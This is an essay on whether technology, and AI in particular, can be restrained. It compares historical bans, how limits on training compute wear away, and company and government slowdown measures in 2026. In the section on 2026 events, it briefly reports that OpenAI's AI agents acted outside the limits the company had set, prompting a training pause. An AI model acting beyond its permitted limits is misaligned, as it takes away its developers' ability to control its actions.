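| Ozone-depleting chemicals: Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Few at first, many later | No | Whether people make them at all |
| Biological weapons: convention of 1972 | Yes, other weapons | Doubtful | Whether most states have them |
| Human cloning: national bans since the 1990s | Yes, other fertility treatment | No | Whether it happens, so far |
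| Heritable gene editing: national bans | Usually, embryo screening | No | Whether it happens, with one known breach |
| Nuclear power: bans and strict rules since the 1960s | Yes | No | How much of it exists, and where |

### Controls that failed

France came closest to banning the printing press. In January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters attacking the Catholic Mass, King Francis I forbade all printing in his kingdom. Within about six weeks he replaced the order with a plan to license twelve printers in Paris. Most rulers wanted to keep the press but limit it to printing what they approved, and their success varied. In Germany, a printer in trouble with one prince could move to the lands of another, and Protestantism spread widely. Protestantism stayed small in Spain and Italy, where inquisitors policed readers as well as books.

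Britain's Parliament first banned the export of cotton and linen machinery in 1774, earlier than the early nineteenth-century date Barnett and colleagues give, and repealed the last of these laws in 1843. Until 1824 it also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater memorised the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machine and left for the United States anyway in 1789. By the end of 1790, a mill in Rhode Island was using his version, about two decades after Arkwright patented the machine in 1769. The export ban probably explains only part of the delay, because the United States also lacked mechanics and capital.

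The American government long treated strong encryption as a munition that companies needed a licence to export. In 1993 it also proposed the Clipper Chip, which would scramble telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Hardly anyone bought it, and the project had ended by 1996. In 2000 the government dropped most of its export limits. Phil Zimmermann, the best-known developer involved, faced a three-year criminal investigation but no charges, although Barnett and colleagues say the government prosecuted developers. The controls did change the technology, because software companies sold foreign customers versions with deliberately weak keys. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted such keys, which let attackers read supposedly secure connections.

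All three cases fit the test, but they fit equally well with another explanation, that the controls failed because officials couldn't detect breaches. Books crossed borders in barrels and saddlebags, Slater carried a design in his head, and anyone could copy encryption software for nothing. The controls might have failed even if the advantage had been small. Nuclear weapons help separate these explanations, because they offer a far greater military advantage than encryption but are much harder to make in secret.

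### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control technology, because no conventional weapon comes close to them. Nobody prevented their invention, though few people tried. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret from Germany, but a French team published its results. In 1946 the United States proposed to give up its bombs after an international authority took ownership of the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

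*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) recounts the more modest bargain that President Eisenhower offered in 1953, in which countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for renouncing the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this into a general rule with inspections, while five states kept their weapons. But the help also spread knowledge and equipment that could be used to make weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

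Many people expected the bomb to spread much further than it has. In 1963, when four countries had it, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, according to Oregon's Medford Mail Tribune (1963). There were actually about six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting India. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today. However, Kennedy was describing what might happen if talks on a nuclear test ban failed, and he had good reason to make it sound alarming.

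The programmes that governments gave up are better evidence. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, estimates that states undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If nine of them led to today's arsenals, governments abandoned between 71% and 76%. Some of these programmes were little more than studies, so the percentage overstates how many states nearly had a bomb. But South Africa had built six bombs before deciding to dismantle them around 1990.

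Germany and Japan have had the industry and skills to build nuclear weapons for decades, and both have prospered without them. This is evidence against the claim that competition forces every capable state to adopt a decisive weapon. A determinist can reply that an American promise to defend them is a substitute for the bomb. That is probably right, but governments create alliances on purpose, so if the reply is right, deliberate policy helped keep both countries from building the weapon. Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that worried the other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect both. They behaved like players in a stag hunt, each content to go without nuclear weapons as long as the other did.

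Other cases support the fear of falling behind. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, although it had never been able to launch them independently, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya ended its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its government. Nobody knows whether nuclear weapons would have prevented these attacks, but leaders elsewhere can conclude that they would have. SIPRI's director says some world leaders now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

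Restraint also helped cut the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026, but it can weaken. In the year before that count, the number deployed on missiles and aircraft rose from 3,912 to 4,012, and North Korea's arsenal grew from 50 to 60, as The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* reports. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, lapsed in February 2026, according to the Polish news site Dziennik.pl's *Trwa światowy wyścig po broń jądrową. Ten raport otwiera oczy*. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising again.

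Barnett and colleagues are right, then, about whether anyone would build nuclear weapons. Their test works less well for the spread of the weapons, because most states that could have acquired this decisive advantage have gone without it for decades. One reason may be that the advantage depends on who already has it. A state that alone has the bomb might be able to win a war outright, but the tenth state to get one mostly gains protection against the other nine. Another reason is that, as Chesterman notes, atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, which supports the view that ease of detection matters as well as advantage.

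### Bans that mostly held

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and convenient chemicals for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed rich countries to halving their production of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to stop almost completely by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and production and use of the chemicals it covers have fallen by about 99%.

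The prospect of a ban helped to create the CFC substitutes that Barnett and colleagues could cite to explain why the ban was easy. In 1987, nobody had a good substitute ready for several important uses. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when it seemed likely. The protocol also changed incentives worldwide, since members stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to convert their factories. This made it a systemic intervention, though only for a narrow group of chemicals. Members could also detect violations. In 2018, scientists reported, based on air measurements, that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

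The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

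By the proposed test, this ban should have been easy to keep, because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons as a substitute. A substitute is evidently not enough if a government can cheat without being caught. But the United States had ended its programme in 1969 and suffered no obvious harm from going without these weapons while its main rival stockpiled them. That suggests the weapons gave little military advantage, because they are slow and hard to aim.

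Human cloning has been a realistic prospect since 1996, when Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Researchers cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013, but no one has credibly claimed the birth of a cloned child. Dozens of countries prohibit human cloning. The case fits the test but supports it only weakly, because few people have ever wanted a clone and those who want children have other ways to have them.

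Heritable gene editing, which makes changes that children can pass on, has a larger potential market. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His breach of the ban did not start a race, and nobody has publicly claimed to have repeated the experiment. That may change, because at least two American start-ups said in 2025 that they intended to research embryo editing.

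Governments can also allow a reproductive technology within limits. Britain permitted in vitro fertilisation but required licences for embryo research and banned experiments on embryos more than 14 days old. Chesterman thinks such limits were unusually easy to set, because everyone could see that the technology was meant to help people have children.

### Resisted temptations

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future effects of AI, is a more systematic attempt to collect cases like these. It looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then picked promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint works,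 but it can't show how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers were looking for successes.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases. The first is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts values it at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The second is nuclear power, which some countries have forgone, losing $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. The third is human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts estimates that such trials for Covid-19 vaccines could have saved $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. The list also includes CFCs, human genetic engineering and biological weapons as plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

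The estimates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the cost of forgoing nuclear power higher, at tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, and the benefit of challenge trials lower, at "many thousands" of lives. It also identifies a more serious problem, that nobody knows who could have collected the money. A country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too. A vaccine maker could not have charged for most of the lives it saved by finishing sooner. So even a technology worth trillions to the world may give its developer no competitive advantage. Geoengineering and challenge trials are therefore weak evidence about the kind of pressure Barnett and colleagues have in mind.

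Nuclear power is closer to an ordinary commercial technology, because a utility can sell the electricity. Italy banned it after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Nuclear plants now produce about 9% of the world's electricity, down from about 17% in the 1990s. Substitutes were available, but they had drawbacks. Coal smoke kills many people, and Italy imports some of its electricity from France, which runs mostly on nuclear power.

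AI Impacts' account of nuclear reactors weakens the distinction between regulating a technology's use and preventing its development. Reactors, like solar panels, at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. AI Impacts says safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build, though researchers disagree about how much of the increase regulation caused. Barnett and colleagues accept that regulating use may be possible. If limits on use can hold back a technology this much, they have also implicitly accepted that regulation may slow development.

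Geoengineering shows how much influence a small scientific community can have. According to AI Impacts, climate scientists treated the subject as taboo until the editor of a leading climate journal broke with this in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. Regulators, by contrast, can be cautious because the public blames them if they approve something harmful but rarely notices if they reject something useful.

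### Whether any case could refute the claim

Drago, who called the argument from convergence unfalsifiable, makes the same objection to this test. If people restrain a technology, the test's defenders can say that it had a substitute or offered no decisive advantage, so no example could count against them. He also accuses Barnett and colleagues of narrowing their thesis. He says they first claim that technologies in general appear as soon as they become possible, but later defend this claim only for technologies with overwhelming advantages.

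The objection is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues give reasons that others can check, such as the price of gas or the time a clone takes to grow up. But they already knew which technologies people had restrained when they chose those reasons, and they never say how large an advantage must be to count as overwhelming or how soon it must arrive. This matters because someone applying the test might have called CFCs hard to replace in 1985 but would have called them easy to replace in 1995.

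A determinist can best answer Drago by fixing the measure of advantage before looking at the results. One version of such a study would work like this:

1. Choose a past date, such as 1950, and list the technologies that engineers and military planners of the time expected to be able to build within twenty years, including those that nobody ever built.
2. Give assessors only documents from before that date. Ask them how much each technology would benefit an adopter, how soon, and how much of the benefit the adopter could get from the best substitute.
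3. Call a technology decisive if the adopter could expect, for example, a 10% rise in national income or a clear victory over an equal opponent within ten years, with less than half of that gain available from a substitute.
4. Count the serious attempts to prevent decisive technologies, and check how many of these technologies still didn't exist thirty years later. Do the same for the others.

The thresholds are arbitrary, but nobody could change them afterwards. If bans on decisive technologies failed no more often than other bans, the test would be useless. A single clear success against a decisive technology would refute the claim that such bans always fail, though not the weaker claim that they usually do. The hardest part would be finding assessors who could disregard what happened next. Determinists could avoid this problem by classifying today's unbuilt technologies now and waiting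 to see what happens. Barnett and colleagues make one such prediction, that full automation will come, but they give no date by which they would admit to being wrong.

Barnett and colleagues' four examples are too few to establish a law. If half of all bans on decisive technologies succeeded, four bans chosen at random would still all fail one time in 16, and they didn't choose their four at random.

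### Missing cases and a short record

Even an honest search of history would probably overcount the failures of restraint, because technologies built despite a ban are more visible than abandoned projects. Suppose that governments make 100 attempts at restraint and half succeed. If historians remember 90% of the failures but only 20% of the successes, they will count 45 failures and 10 successes, and put the success rate at about 18%. Maas argues that people also misread the successes they do remember, assuming that the abandoned technology could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

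Someone who collects examples of restraint can just as easily make the opposite mistake and count cases that don't show it. Maas lists about 160 candidates and says many need much more analysis. His essay includes the Tokugawa firearms ban, but later historians have rejected most of that story. It also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were heavy and gave drivers little range. Some of his other examples are delays that nobody chose. People wove cloth for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because no one had thought of it. Like the slow spread of movable type in China, such delays don't show that governments can steer technology.

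Motives are hard to establish even with good records. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of both danger and cost, and a historian can emphasise either. If cost alone would have ended the project, it was not a case of restraint. Maas may be right that safety worries or treaty commitments were decisive in some cases, but establishing this for each case requires archival work that few of the 160 have had.

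The record is also short. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, the Montreal Protocol has been in force for 37, and Dolly the sheep was born 30 years ago. A restraint with a 2% chance of breaking down each year has a 55% chance of lasting 30 years but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. Thirty years without a cloned child is therefore weak evidence that none will be born in the next hundred. The ban on CFCs is more likely to last, because refrigerator makers have redesigned their products and would gain little from going back. The nuclear restraints lack this protection because governments must keep renewing the alliances and inspections that make a bomb seem unnecessary.

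## Whether AI is easier or harder to steer than earlier technologies

A developer needs a huge data centre full of specialised chips to train one of the most capable AI models, and inspectors could find it much as they can find a uranium enrichment plant. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who gets hold of that file can copy it for almost nothing. If copies spread, nobody could find them all, just as nobody could find every copy of an encryption program.

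| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption software | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who expects to gain from it | Some governments | Most companies, many individuals | Nearly every government and company, many individuals |
| What a maker needs | Reactors or enrichment plants | A computer and a good programmer | A huge data centre for a leading model, much less for an older one |
| What a copier needs | Much the same as the first maker | An internet connection | The weights, and enough chips to run them |
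| What inspectors can find | Plants, fuel and test explosions | Very little | Large data centres, though not what the chips are doing |

Governments therefore have much more control over a model before its weights leave the developer than afterwards.

### What makes AI harder to steer

Unlike CFCs, which were useful to a few industries, AI could be useful to almost all of them because, as Barnett and colleagues argue, a machine could in principle perform any task. They expect a country that refuses AI to quickly fall far behind the rest of the world. Investors are betting heavily on AI's value. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

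A ban on AI would be very unpopular because so many people benefit from it, but a limit on the most capable models would leave the others available. A company could keep using this year's model instead of next year's. By the test that Barnett and colleagues apply to nuclear power, having this substitute makes frontier models easier to restrain than AI as a whole. The more each new model adds, the worse the older one is as a substitute.

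AI also has military uses, and they are hard to separate from civilian ones. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs need about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference, but they have no such measurement for an AI model. *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay co-written by Mustafa Suleyman, who then led the AI company Inflection, points out that the systems that drive cars can also drive tanks. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell to ordinary customers.

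People who want to control AI worry most that it can be copied. The weights of Llama 1, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers, leaked within days of the model's announcement in 2023. Many developers now deliberately publish the weights of their models, which are then called "open-weight". Suleyman and his co-author expected open versions of leading models to appear two or three years after the originals, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were only about three months behind the leaders on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models.

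A government that restrains the leading companies may therefore gain only months before others catch up. It could gain somewhat more time if the followers depend on the leaders, for example by training on the leaders' model outputs, because slowing the leaders would then slow the followers too.

### What makes AI easier to steer

Only a few companies train the most capable models. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says leading AI research is concentrated in a few very large technology firms and the investors and agencies that support them. A regulator has far fewer organizations to deal with than officials had when they tried to control printing or encryption.

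These companies all depend on the same suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. No comparable bottleneck existed for textile machinery, which a skilled mechanic could build from memory. Since 2022, the United States has used the bottleneck in chip supply to keep the best chips from China. But chip controls mainly limit training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and *The AI power paradox* warns that governments can therefore do little to stop a model spreading once someone has trained it.

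Data centres are also hard to hide. The largest now draw around a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and their buildings and cooling equipment show up in satellite images. But an outside observer can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so an inspector would need access to the computers or to the people who run them.

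Skilled researchers are scarce too. Drago recounts that Meta offered one a billion dollars and, when the researcher refused, reportedly had to add another half a billion. He infers that talented people can still change AI's direction by choosing what to work on, and that Mechanize calls its goal inevitable because it needs to recruit them.

Scarcity also gives one company a way to influence the others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race by trying to lead,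 and Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

Researchers may lose this influence as AI does more of their work. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If models eventually do most of the research, a researcher's refusal to take part will have much less effect.

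### Whether full automation is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues think AI's economic value determines what form it will take. They compare two ways to improve room cleaning. A company could give a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, or it could build a humanoid robot that does the whole job. The equipment still requires a person in every room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without anyone having to be there. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will mostly assist workers at first, but they apply the same reasoning to virtually every job in the long run.

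The example shows that robots could do more work, but not that they would do it more cheaply. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and takes ten minutes to clean a room, so the labour costs $3.33 a room. A robot that costs $5 a room would be more expensive than the cleaner, however many robots a factory can make, while one that costs $2 would be cheaper. Better equipment would also make the cleaner cheaper. If it cut the cleaning time to one minute, the labour would cost only 33 cents a room.

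That may not save many jobs, however, even if tools that assist workers take over the whole market. The cleaner now does the work of ten, so unless people want ten times as many clean rooms, most cleaners will need other work.

Drago's hope that workers will buy such tools and stay competitive depends on timing, because it requires that workers still have money to spend and that autonomous AI still has weaknesses people can make up for. He wrote in late 2025 and relied partly on the unreliability of AI agents at the time. That part of his argument is now weaker. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Drago admits that he can't guarantee his approach will work, and adds that Mechanize can't guarantee its own.

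Chess gives some support to Mechanize's view. For several years after computers overtook the best players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but today's programs gain almost nothing from human help. However, most jobs have less definite rules than chess. Researchers could test the two views by giving the same real work to people with AI and to AI alone, counting the full cost, including mistakes, and repeating the comparison with each new generation of models. Barnett and colleagues are probably right about what is cheapest if the human contribution shrinks towards nothing in one occupation after another, and Drago is probably right if it levels off.

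The cheapest method doesn't always win, though. Large airliners carry two pilots because regulators require it, even though automation handles most of the flight. No airline loses customers by paying for the second pilot, since its rivals have to pay too. So another test would be whether countries that require human involvement in fields such as medicine or lending lose much business to countries that don't.

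Jedlička makes a related criticism of several forecasts of gradual AI catastrophe, which he says assume that people will hardly resist. He mentions one model of self-improving AI that explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. The room-cleaning example also leaves out resistance, such as voting, strikes and lawsuits.

### How a limit on compute wears away

Because chips are scarce and data centres are visible, many proposals would limit the compute a developer may use to train a model. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it will be a ninth of the original amount after two years and 1/27 after three. A fixed limit will eventually allow the model it was meant to prevent.

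Estimates of how fast AI algorithms are becoming more efficient differ. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) put the halving time for language models at about eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Besiroglu and Erdil later co-founded Mechanize. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

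Suppose that a government sets the limit at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous capability needs today. With a yearly improvement of g, the limit keeps the capability out of reach for log(10)/log(g) years:

| Estimate | Yearly improvement (g) | Compute needed after three years | How long the limit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 1/5 | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slowest | 1.8 times | 1/6 | 3.9 years |
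| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 1/23 | 2.2 years |
| Round figure | 3 times | 1/27 | 2.1 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 1/64 | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fastest | 5.3 times | 1/147 | 1.4 years |

These figures may exaggerate what small developers can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help large models far more than small ones.

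A government could keep the limit equally strict by lowering it as algorithms improve. At the threefold rate, it would have to divide the limit by three every year. Each reduction would make the limit easier to break. If a forbidden training run costs $1 billion at first, an equally capable one costs about $37 million after three years and $1.4 million after six, even if chips get no cheaper. The number of organisations that could afford one would grow from a handful of companies to thousands. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres, and the limit would begin to restrict harmless work.

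If inspectors can reliably detect training runs down to a thousandth of the compute that the capability needs today, updating the limit works for 6.3 years at the threefold rate, compared with 2.1 years for the fixed limit. It works three times as long as the fixed limit at every rate in the table, because a thousandfold fall takes three times as long as a tenfold one. That is a long delay in AI, but updating eventually stops working unless inspection also improves.

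The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of this sort, though crossing it brings extra safety duties rather than a ban. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, an equally capable model would need about 3.7 × 10²³ calculations after three years and could escape the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold.

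Amodei would rather the law refer to what a model can do. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds, and the government to block models that cross them without matching improvements in safety. Such a threshold doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, but somebody has to judge when a model has crossed it, and he proposes no specific values. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. These limits could also slow the search for better algorithms. If they cut the yearly improvement from threefold to twofold, the fixed limit in the example would last 3.3 years instead of 2.1.

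The value of these delays depends on how long safety research takes. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Most of the limits in the table would provide that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for dangerous models, and dropped a promise to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as the argument from competition predicts. By June the company had pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. That condition makes sense for a developer in a stag hunt, though Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* mocked it on the grounds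 that at least one rival would always refuse.

A letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July and became associated with calls for a slower pace. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents acted outside the limits it had set. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. After further incidents in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. In a 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI described that pause as costly and said it didn't know whether its rivals kept to comparable standards.

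Amodei's September plan had three steps. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. OpenAI soon matched the first step. According to thezvi, neither company has given evaluators all the access employees have, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

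| Measure in 2026 | Local or systemic | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause promise, February | Local | Nothing to match, since it removed a restraint |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Systemic in aim | No formal agreement by mid-August |
| EU powers over general-purpose models, August | Systemic within the EU | All who sell there must comply |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Local | Anthropic delayed a training run in November, for its own reasons |
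| Outside evaluators at Anthropic, September | Local | OpenAI made the same commitment |
| US–China dialogue and incident hotline, September | Systemic in aim | Both governments take part |
| White House accord, September | Systemic in aim, within the United States | Six companies signed |
| Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait, November | Local | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

The European powers are the only measure in the table that legally binds competitors. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, order changes, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July, however, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later.

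Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors at companies, but no court can enforce it. The American and Chinese governments agreed to talk and to report incidents to each other, which could reduce distrust but doesn't limit what either country may build.

On 30 November Amodei announced the most specific restraints so far. Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve the model's behaviour and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more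 capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, because he thinks voluntary measures aren't enough.

Lifland's group estimated how much these measures would slow AI down:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
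| 60–90-day wait, if the law covers every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

By contrast, in the group's model, the six-week delay in pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay and most of the lost time is made up elsewhere in the company. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. UA.News reports that Amodei also expects smaller experiments to offset some of the delay, though by no means all. A wait after every new AI model has a larger effect because it interrupts the process by which each one speeds up work on the next. All these estimates are medians from a model of events that haven't happened, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain.

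Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can check whether the pretraining delay is real, since only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when its safety work is good enough. But Anthropic's share prospectus in October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company postponed something. Anthropic also kept selling new products and released two models on 9 November. Investors didn't visibly punish it for slowing down. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

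OpenAI copied the evaluators, which took relatively little time. It responded to the delay and waiting period, which would take longer, by proposing limits that everyone would share. This is what one would expect from companies that are willing to slow down together but afraid to do it alone. A law could remove that fear within one country. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead is right, a law that delayed American companies by up to five months would use up much of that lead, but Chinese developers would not necessarily overtake them. The slowdown Lifland wants would last many years, far longer than the lead, so China would have to slow down too.

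## What global steering would require and what it would risk

The American and Chinese governments haven't agreed to slow AI development together, but nobody has shown that they never could. "Impossible" can mean that something could never happen, that today's institutions can't bring it about, or that people could bring it about only by making sacrifices most would refuse.

Proving that technology can never be steered would require ruling out every possible arrangement of governments, including those nobody has tried. Historical evidence isn't enough, because it covers only institutions that have existed. No organisation in 1900 could have eradicated a disease, but in 1980 the World Health Organization announced that smallpox was gone.

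It is much easier to show that present institutions are too weak to steer technology than to show that better ones are impossible. Any of five countries can veto a UN Security Council decision, and none of this year's accords on AI limits what both American and Chinese developers may build. Barnett and colleagues write that forgoing a technology seems beyond "our capabilities", but this describes people as they are organised now. To call the outcome inevitable, they also have to assume that people won't organise themselves better in time.

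Whether people would refuse what global steering would require depends on what they fear. In January 2020, hardly any democracy would have considered confining its population at home. By early April, as COVID-19 spread, governments had told about half the world's people to stay home.

### What could stop competition from deciding

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers usually won fights over territory with hunter-gatherers, who moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease, so most people would probably have voted against the change, but Stone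 Age societies had no way to hold a vote.

Assadi thinks three conditions could prevent such a future. One is a world government, which could forbid a harmful practice everywhere, however much its users would gain. Countries might form it voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest. He notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. The 95% figure is too high, because a country that outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would reach about 76%. Rivals with nuclear weapons could still resist it.

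Strong multilateral coordination could steer technology globally without a central ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into fishing spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved one place along each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones, and they enforced the system themselves. Governments can't watch each other as easily as fishers can. They could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, but someone would still have to detect the breach, and inspection software can be rigged. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate but secretly accepted fake warheads. The winning program accepted an object containing very little fissile material.

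The remaining condition is a strong advantage for defence. A group that nobody can conquer can keep a way of life that would lose in open competition, as hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands did while farmers had no ships that could reach them. This would let each group steer itself without letting anyone steer the whole technological system, so the impossibility claim could be true even in a world that avoided an evolutionary future.

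Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defence | neither of the others)

If each condition has a 30% chance of holding when the earlier ones fail, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 34%. Assadi rightly concludes that anyone who dismisses this possibility must be very confident that at least one condition will hold, but no single condition has to be very likely. If each condition's chance of holding rises to 63%, the minimum falls to 5%.

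The true probability could be much higher than the bound. A world government might let competition continue, or it might collapse. Even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life. Assadi also leaves aside whether anyone could know enough to choose well, though he very much doubts it.

### Bostrom's urn

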